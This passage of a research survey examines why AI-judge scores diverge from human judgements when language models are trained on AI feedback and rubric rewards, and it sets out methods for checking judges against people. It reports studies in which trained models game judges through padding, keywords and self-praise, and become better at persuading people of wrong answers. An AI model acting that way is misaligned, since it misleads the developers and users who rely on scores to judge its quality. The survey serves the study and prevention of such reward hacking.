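The covariance measures how much quality and bias rise and fall together. It is zero when they are independent, and quality then always improves. It is negative when the features a judge overrates make answers worse, for example when padding makes the useful part hard to find. If the negative covariance outweighs the variance of quality, training makes answers worse. The average score still goes up, because it changes by the variance of the score divided by $\lambda$, which can't be negative.

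Early in training, a model has many real improvements to make, so its answers vary a lot in quality. As those improvements run out, its answers differ less in quality, but padding may still raise the score. Quality would then rise, peak and decline while the score kept rising steadily. Wang and colleagues use the term reward hacking for cases where bias grows and true quality stagnates or falls.

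### Where the bias comes from

Length and style are the most familiar sources of the gap. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, and reinforcement learning at first made the plans much longer. They attribute this to longer plans having more chances to meet each criterion and to AI judges tending to overrate length. To counter it, they penalised any final plan over a fixed limit but let the model reason at any length. People often favour longer answers too, as Lee and colleagues' raters did, so length widens the gap only if the judge overrates it more than people do. A judge can also favour shorter answers, as Qian's mostly did.

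A judge may also overrate text that resembles its own. For this reason, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, excluded answers written by Google's Gemma, the judge's model family, from one experiment. A second scoring model, built on Meta's Llama, rated Llama's answers to mathematics questions above other models' answers, so they discarded those Llama answers too. They found no such preference for Llama's stories. Training on AI feedback could strengthen this bias, because each time the judge favours text like its own, the trained model's writing moves closer to the judge's.

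In the example with equal spreads, the measured gain is 2.5 units when the training judge is reused for evaluation, twice the 1.25 units measured by unbiased readers. With a held-out judge whose biases are equally large and have a correlation of $r$ with the training judge's, the measured gain is $1.25 + 1.25r$ units, or about 1.9 at $r = 0.5$. Models that learnt from similar text may share many biases.

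Optimisation can find such biases without being directed to them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that came to exploit a judge's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in its earlier revisions suggested that it would. Copying the right words was an easier way to earn reward than being precise.

Rubrics add another problem, because the reward ignores any quality the criteria leave out. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges did worse with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones, and giving the models more compute to write rubrics did not eliminate the difference.

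### Weak and strong training judges at Scale AI

The most detailed study of these problems is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), from the data-labelling company Scale AI. It separated mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself.

In their version of the rubric reward, criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if it decides that the criterion holds and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

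$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives weight 5 to advising the patient to see a doctor, 3 to listing three symptoms of an illness, and −2 to recommending a drug that doesn't exist. An answer that gives the advice, lists two symptoms and recommends no fake drug earns $(5+0+2)/10 = 0.7$. If the model adds a third symptom that is wrong, and the judge counts the symptoms without checking them, the reward rises to 1.0.

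Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers, but these scores were not used in training.

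Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked 300 test prompts for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
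| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two in three newly credited criteria had no support from any panel member. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

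The rejected share could have risen even if the policy got no better at fooling the judge. If the judge wrongly credits 25 new criteria in every interval while the number of genuine new successes falls from 39 to 13 as learning slows, the rejected share climbs from 39% to about 66%. The scores are better evidence that the policy did improve at fooling the judge. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

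On HealthBench, which used different prompts, physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of field and judge once, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the difference.

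An AI model sorted more than 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit into three kinds of mistake. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35% it inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or general relevance in place of the exact point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in almost the same proportions. A stronger judge of the same type may therefore leave fewer mistakes for a model to exploit, but still some of each kind.

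All of these verdicts come from AI models. Medical and science experts labeled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote those answers. No humans rated the trained policies' outputs, so the study measures a gap between AI judges rather than between people and automatic metrics.

The results for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also need caution because it matched the expert labels about as well as the panel members did. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the experts about which criteria an answer passed or failed, the panel members scored from 79.4 to 81.3, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel rejected 15–21% of this judge's new credits, but the experts might have agreed with either the panel or the judge. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so there is better reason to trust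 the panel over it.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when their instructions included the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when the rubric was left out.

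The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what went wrong.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. These figures fit the explanation that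 the rubrics encouraged padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training with rebalanced rubrics.

The judges without the rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to false claims, and mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the long answers that training had produced. The reversal therefore comes partly from replacing one set of written instructions with another. Patients who valued thoroughness might have preferred the trained policy, and physicians checking facts might have disliked it even more than the panel did.

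The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench prompts. Where both versions of the panel had a majority winner, the version without the rubric chose the original model on 57% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but judges who don't see the rubric can't be influenced by its balance. A more likely reason for their milder verdict is that answers grew less on these prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters.

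### Dropped criteria and injected biases

Two other experiments from 2026 found a similar divergence with different judges. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model on a hard subset of HealthBench. Both scores rose until about step 240. The training judge's score then climbed to 72%, while Claude's fell from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In the science experiment, Claude's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one judge's scores rose while the other's fell, though Claude's own errors might have changed as the trained model's style did.

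The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best score reached at any point in training rose by about two points in science and hardly changed in medicine. Most of the benefit therefore came from a smaller decline after the peak, and a developer could also avoid that decline by stopping training earlier. Even with dropout, the training judge's scores remained about 38 points above Claude's in medicine and 30 in science.

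Wang and colleagues added the bias term themselves so that they could observe its effect. Alongside an ordinary rubric judge, a second judge gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3 4B with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for eight combinations in total. In six of them, the model learnt to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it did not, and the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

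The policy exploited a bonus sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, it started exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116, but didn't start exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which mostly appeared in poor answers, until step 478. A bias towards a feature of good answers may therefore be the hardest to notice in time, because the real score rises with it at first.

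A second AI judge can also miss the damage, as happened with the self-praise policy. That policy met 23.7% of the requirements in a separate instruction-following test, while a policy trained without any added bonus met 33.3%. Yet on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, the self-praise policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The difference is small, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits learnt from the bonus happened to suit that judge too. Because they chose the size of the bonus, the experiment shows how training exploits a bias but doesn't measure how large the biases of ordinary judges are.

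### How much of human preference fits into written criteria

A longer rubric would help only if people can put what they value into words. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues published a test of this using 317 million recorded human judgements on 2.8 million texts. The judgements spanned seven fields and included upvotes on stories, acceptances of scientific papers and decisions to adopt software changes.

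The researchers compared two ways of predicting these choices. In the first, several algorithms proposed criteria, a language model scored every text on them, and a trained model combined the scores. In the second, they trained a model directly on the texts and people's choices, with the criteria scores as an additional input. They call the difference in accuracy between the two the articulability gap. They measured accuracy as the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so guessing would score 0.5.

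For upvotes on stories, the written criteria scored about 0.67 and the full model 0.79, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing. That share depends on which cues count as irrelevant to quality. The researchers estimate that removing all such cues would lower the full model's score towards 0.73 and raise the criteria's share to roughly 72%.

Averaged by field, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They predicted experts' selections best and votes by large groups worst. In peer review, for example, they captured 64% for prizes and 58% for citations. Adding criteria, improving their wording and using stronger judges did not close the gap. When two people compared texts on which the predictors differed, they often pointed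 to clear writing, surprise or novelty, which are hard to specify for a judge.

A rubric that omits part of what readers value can widen the gap even if the judge makes no mistakes and training harms nothing. In the best-of-16 example, if the rubric covers criteria that account for 60% of the variance in what readers value, and the other 40% is independent of them, the judge still prefers the selected answer to a random one on 94% of prompts. Readers prefer it on about 86%, because selecting on the rubric doesn't improve the qualities it omits.

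Training on written criteria might also worsen the qualities they miss. Spangher and colleagues looked for signs of this by collecting 18 answers to each prompt from three families of language models and adding human-written ones. On average, the answer the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile by the written criteria, while the answer that scored highest on the criteria ranked only at about the 60th percentile by the full model. For a story prompt about a necromancer, the top answer by the criteria was a scene full of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model's top answer was a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice. No readers chose between these generated texts, and the researchers did not train a policy on either score, so the experiment only suggests what training on written criteria might lose.

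### Why the gap may stay small

Stronger judges leave less bias for a model to exploit. In the Scale AI study, the panel's overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.95 points in medicine when the strong judge supplied the reward and by 2.26 points when the weak judge did. In science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that weak judges could not tell expert human writing from a model's, while more capable ones could. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional questions with rubrics written by experts, most of the AI judges tested agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. However, the answers came from ordinary models, not from models trained to score well with those judges.

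A developer can also update the judge as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories, with another copy of the same model as the judge and Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Measured by Claude's scores, training on the weak judge's scores produced only 8% of the improvement that training directly on Claude's scores did. Claude's scores for the stories began to fall within a few hundred steps. Regularly fine-tuning the weak judge on Claude's written assessments of the latest stories recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training used, and all of it with a third as many. Rewriting the judge's rubric recovered at most 35%. The method could in principle use human experts, but Ye and Benton tested it only with an AI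 model in that role.

Limits on drift help mainly by ending training near the peak in quality, before the stage in which the score rises while quality falls. In the formula for reinforcement learning, a larger penalty $\lambda$ reduces the gains in quality and in bias by the same factor, so quality's share of the gain stays the same. To find the peak without a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the policy is still learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, while the weak judges' own rewards gave no signal to stop.

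People have also favored some models trained with imperfect AI judges. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model to score them. A version of that model was the worst judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, agreeing with the panel on only 62% of medical criteria because it gave credit too easily. Yet in an evaluation that took 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of goals. The length limit and the requirement that the judge name specific faults may have prevented the worst exploitation. The result shows that people can notice a real improvement after training with a lenient judge, but it doesn't show whether a judge would have reported a larger one.

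*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a smaller human check in which three evaluators compared each of 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the new model on all three qualities they rated, most clearly on factual support. The other model, DR Tulu, was also trained with rubric rewards, so the test compares two versions of the method rather than AI feedback with human feedback.

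Human labels are also biased. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that training on preferences can amplify an unwanted habit that accompanies good answers, because a label records only which answer was preferred, not why. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, both policies wrote longer summaries, so a judge's preference for longer summaries would hardly affect the difference between their gaps, $D$.

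That reassurance holds only for biases that people and the judge share. Suppose people's ratings in the best-of-16 example also contain a bias, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$ with the judge's bias. Selecting by the judge's score raises the judge's rating by 2.5 units and people's by $1.25(1+r)$, and selecting by people's ratings does the reverse. Relative to people, the judge therefore overrates the answers it selected by $1.25(1-r)$ and underrates the answers people selected by the same amount, a difference of $2.5(1-r)$ units. At $r = 0.9$ the difference is only 0.25. If the biases are uncorrelated, it is 2.5, twice what it would be if people had no bias.

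## Choosing the metrics and collecting the human judgements

Nobody can know in advance how many biases a judge shares with people, so a study should score the same answers with several metrics that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Three are usually enough: the judge used in training, a held-out judge, and a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's ratings.

### What the three metrics can show

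The study should include the training judge, even though it is the metric most likely to overrate the policy. If its score did not rise, the policy learnt little from the feedback, and a small gap between human and automatic judgements would not be evidence about AI feedback.

A held-out judge, one not used in training, shows whether a policy's gains depend on the judge it was trained with. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with small judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. A stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave very low scores to the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, while the scores of those trained with reasoning judges declined less.

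A separate evaluator can still make the same errors as the judge used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained small Qwen models with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and evaluated them all with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B and the Qwen judge come from different developers, but GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller model from the same family as the evaluator and may share its biases. Policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B would need an evaluator from another family.

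The third measure depends on the task. A program can run code, compare an answer with a known solution, or check whether a summary of the computer post gives the price as 5000kr. The measure can be narrow because it is meant to catch errors that language models tend to share. The table shows how to read it alongside the judges and the human raters. Each entry describes the change from the baseline model.

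| Training judge | Held-out judge | Independent measure | People | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | Flat or down | The policy exploits mistakes peculiar to the training judge |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | The AI judges share a bias that people lack |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | The answers improved in ways that raters miss or don't value |
| Up | Up | Flat or down | Up | People and judges like the answers more, but the answers are no more correct |
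| Up | Up | Up | Up | The gain is real, though its size may still differ between metrics |

The second row is the easiest to misread. If the independent measure covers only prices, the judges may have detected an improvement elsewhere that hurried raters missed. Having more careful raters read some of the same answers would show whether this happened.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two quick tests for any metric. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened answers that score lower than the originals. Stability measures how little the score moves when an answer is reworded without changing its quality. A researcher could take the trained policy's answers, change a price or delete a fact, and check whether each metric's score falls. Ryan and colleagues used a language model to devise ways of worsening answers. It would be wise to write some by hand as well,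 in case the faults that language models don't think to introduce are also the ones they overlook when judging.

### Checking a judge against people

The simplest check on an automatic judge compares how often it agrees with people and how often people agree with one another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, using 60 items and three raters for each of two question-and-answer forums. The judge agreed with people on 62–80% of items, and people agreed with one another on 69–77%, so the judge was roughly as reliable as another person. But the check covered only answers to questions, so it doesn't directly support the win rates for summaries, which include some of the paper's highest. For example, GPT-5-nano preferred one trained model's output to the reference summary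 83% of the time.

A judge can also score answers consistently without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. These correlations may not carry over to current models, because the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the nine raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97, far higher than most studies find. With any model, though, repeated queries measure only the noise in a judge's scores.

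An agreement rate doesn't show how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that an LLM judge either passes or fails. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the others' labels. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

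Because a judge costs less than a person, the comparison gives it an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowdworkers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. With enough data, a judge could therefore beat an expert even if it came closer on 20% of items and was further away on 35%. Even so, none of the six models from 2024 that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations. They warn that a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, so a failure may be due to the task as well as the judge. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied the test at close to its minimum size, with three graduate students and sets of 74 and 72 questions.

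*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger et al., 2026) used a measure from this test on arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 crowdworkers compared 10 pairs of arguments from a pool of 50 and had to pick a winner in each pair. The judge, GPT-5-mini, came at least as close to the other raters as the excluded person did 84% of the time. Even random choices would score fairly high on this measure, because the judge gets credit whenever it makes the same choice as the person. People agreed with one another on only 56% of pairs, which implies that the majority side had at most about 67% of the votes on average. A judge that tossed a coin would pick the majority side half the time, and on the other half it would match a person in the minority at least 33% of the time, for a score of about $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.33 = 66\%$. GPT-5-mini clearly beat that score and chose the majority's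 argument in 72% of pairs, so it looks like a fair substitute for one crowdworker on this topic.

Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdsourcing rarely allows. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, replaces one of the labels with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. The judge passes if agreement reliably stays within a margin of the all-human figure, which by default lets disagreement grow by a tenth. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so alpha may fall to 0.34. If alpha starts at 0.80, it may fall only to 0.78.

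Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a default prompt and in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompting methods, although trying five methods also makes it more likely that a judge passes by chance. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement between people for a judge to preserve. Alpha was 0.118 for the raters of the plastics arguments and 0.070 for the readers of short stories described earlier.

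Passing either test doesn't rule out a human-metric gap. A judge can agree with the majority more often than a typical rater does and still favour the same model in every disagreement. Researchers should therefore count how many disagreements favour each model, using more than 100 pairs. At 80% agreement, 100 pairs give only 20 disagreements. A split of 14 to 6 would correspond to a gap of 8 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

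### Checking again on the trained outputs

A judge can become less accurate on a policy's answers during training even though the judge never changes. In the best-of-16 example from the previous section, with equal spreads of quality and bias, the judge's score correlates at 0.71 with true quality among ordinary answers. Among the selected answers, this falls to about 0.48, a drop that a check on ordinary answers would miss. The correlation falls because selection leaves mostly high scores, which differ little from one another, and some are high because of quality while others are high because of bias.

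Agreement between a judge and people can rise even when the judge favours selected answers more often than people do. When the judge and a reader who always recognises the better answer compare two ordinary answers, they agree on 75% of pairs, and their disagreements are split evenly between the two answers. When they compare a selected answer with an ordinary one, they agree on about 85% because the difference in quality is usually larger, but the judge prefers the selected answer on 94% of prompts and the reader on 83%.

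*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared the verdicts of several automatic judges with people's on 100 factual answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. Most judges agreed with people more often after training, and Qwen2.5 72B reached 95% agreement. The paper suggests that the trained models gave more definite answers, which are easier to mark. No judge accepted an answer that people had rejected, so there was no sign that the models had learned to produce wrong answers that fooled the judges. But a change in a judge's error rate can still distort the comparison. If a judge wrongly rejected 11% of a model's answers before training and 5% after, it would overstate the improvement by 6 points.

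*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a more demanding check. Its three authors used the judge's definitions to rate the harmfulness of 150 answers from 11 models, without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Alpha was 0.786 between the judge and the average of two raters, and 0.807 between the third rater and that average. The judge rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than the human raters did, so the authors trusted it to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels of harm.

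That is reasonable if the judge is equally lenient throughout training, but if it becomes more lenient as the policy changes, the trend would be distorted too. The sample also spanned a wide range of judge scores, which makes a high correlation more likely. A study of the gap should report agreement separately for the baseline and each trained policy.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *PROBE* that training over-optimised the rewards from an AI judge. After a study with human labels, they also re-scored every method with fixed rules.

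### Who rates, and what they may check

The choice of raters depends on whose judgement matters for the claim. Crowdworkers can represent ordinary readers on everyday topics. Medical notes need clinicians, because a fluent note with the wrong dose may look excellent to anyone else. Members of the research team can apply a detailed definition consistently, but they may know what result the team hopes for, and they are a poor guide to what users like. The choice may also affect the size of the gap between human and automatic judgements. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria predicted experts' selections better than they predicted votes by large groups, so a rubric-based judge might agree more with specialists than with the public.

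Users' behaviour is another kind of evidence. One of the datasets that Ryan and colleagues used records whether programmers accepted or rejected a suggested piece of code. The rank correlation between these decisions and an AI judge's scores was 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.03 for Qwen3 32B. For ratings of chatbot helpfulness, the same two models reached 0.26 and 0.33. A check against ratings may therefore reveal little about how well a judge predicts behaviour. Programmers may also reject good code for reasons that a judge can't detect, such as having just decided to write something else.

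Researchers then have to decide whether raters may check facts. Someone who reads only a summary of the computer post can't tell that 7000kr is the wrong price, while someone who has the post can, given time. Without checks, the ratings measure first impressions, which may be what matters for a chatbot whose users rarely verify anything. Ratings made with checks are closer to a measure of quality. If the budget permits, one group can judge quickly and another can check, and the difference between the groups shows how much of the gap between people and automatic judges comes from errors that people missed. Automatic judges should have the same access to information as the raters, because if only the raters can search the web, a gap may reflect only that difference.

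Raters should see the answers in random order, without the model's name, the training step or any automatic score. They may still recognise a model by recurring features of its answers, such as the stray full stops in Lee and colleagues' summaries. A researcher can test for this by asking raters at the end to guess which answers came from the same model.

### The same question for people and judges

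A difference in instructions can be mistaken for a difference in judgement, as probably happened with evasive answers in Bai and colleagues' tests. The safest course is to write the instructions for people and give the judge the same text, as Ryan and colleagues did for their standard AI judges by reusing each task's original human annotation prompt. How the outputs are presented also matters. If people rank four summaries side by side while the judge scores each one alone, people can notice that one summary omits the price because another includes it, but the judge can't make that comparison. Formatting can also differ, because people usually see bold headings where the judge gets the asterisks that produce them.

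When the training judge used a rubric, a study can test both people and the judge with and without it. Some people and some queries to the judge get the rubric, and the rest are asked only which answer is better. Suppose people and the judge both favour the AI-feedback model on 70% of prompts with the rubric and 50% without it. A study that gave the rubric only to the judge would report a 20-point gap caused entirely by the rubric. If people still favoured the model on only 50% of prompts when given the rubric, they would be applying its criteria differently from the judge.

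### Ratings, rankings and ties

Even with identical instructions, the format in which judgements are collected can change the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, a study of 2023 models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators judge the same pairs of answers in two formats. In one, annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. They also collected judgements from GPT-3.5 in both formats. For both people and the model, the two formats gave different verdicts in about 60% of comparisons.

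| Verdicts from ratings and rankings | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement came from pairs that were tied in one format but had a winner in the other. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, people's preferences reversed about a third of the time.

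Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choice matched the combined choice of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scoring the agreement between people's ratings and rankings the same way gives $40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1\%$. Switching between ratings and rankings therefore seems to have caused little more disagreement than asking another person, although the two figures combine raters in different ways.

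The format's effect on model evaluation is more worrying. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, a small 2023 model. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. When they chose between answers, the rankings-based reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-based one by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the rankings-based model raised it by 4.3 points and the ratings-based one by 5.0. Which reward model did better therefore depended on the evaluation format, and the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. The 0.7-point difference in the ratings could easily be chance, so the firmer finding is that the rankings-based model's 5.9-point lead in direct choices disappeared when people rated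 answers separately.

Side-by-side choices can hide failures that separate ratings reveal. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily for being too dense and not following the instructions. However, separate ratings lead to more ties, because many answers get the same score. People's ratings tied in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% when they chose directly. A study should pick one format for its main result, use it for both people and automatic judges, and run the other on a subset.

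Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie for GPT-3.5 when its choice changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 47% of pairs. Such a tie differs from a person's decision that two answers are equal, because a model that always picks the first answer may be recorded as tying even when one answer is much better. It is better to give both people and the model an explicit tie option, and to report order effects separately.

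If a study forbids ties and undecided raters choose at random, the average win rate is the same as if ties counted as half a win. But if undecided raters tend to pick the longer answer, forcing a choice creates an apparent preference for length.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Some raters may have no settled preference for a judge to match. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. They draw on decades of survey research and two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a set of prompts rated for harmfulness, one annotator gave 100 to a request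 for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

In PRISM, annotators' scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of these pairs, all with exactly the same text. They attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences made up on the spot. These percentages cover only pairs with large inconsistencies, so they don't mean that people usually lack real preferences.

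They propose four tests, which a study of the gap could include at modest cost:

- Show the same pair to the same rater again after some time.
- Reword the prompt without changing its meaning.
- Swap the order of the answers.
- See whether a rater takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

None of these tests detects when raters consistently understand a word differently from each other. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean kind, and both could pass every test. Asking some raters to explain their choices would reveal these differences.

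Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of raters' inconsistency is systematic, so it does not average out as random inconsistency would, though they agree that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth using. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour people with extreme opinions.

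Inattention could also explain some of the data, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Both datasets also use 100-point scales, and a rater whose use of the scale drifts may still reliably pick the better of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

Inconsistent human judgements affect the human-metric gap differently depending on their cause. Random choices only pull people's win rate towards 50%, whereas choices that depend on wording or order can move it in either direction. A study can report the gap both for all pairs and for only the pairs on which repeated judgements agree. It should keep all the raters in the main result, because removing the inconsistent ones changes whose opinions are included.

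### When people and judges approve of wrong answers

Human and automatic scores can match even when the answers are bad. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models of the time on human feedback could make people approve of more answers without making more of the answers correct. The models became better at convincing people, including of wrong answers. An AI judge that predicts human approval well would also score those wrong answers highly.

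Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and raters accept 90% of the correct answers both times. They accept 30% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, because the wrong answers have become more persuasive.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers that raters accept | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 66\%$ |
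| After training | 60% | 55% | $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 76\%$ |

Human approval rises by 10 points while correctness stays the same. If the judge's approval also rises by 10 points, the gap between human and metric scores doesn't change.

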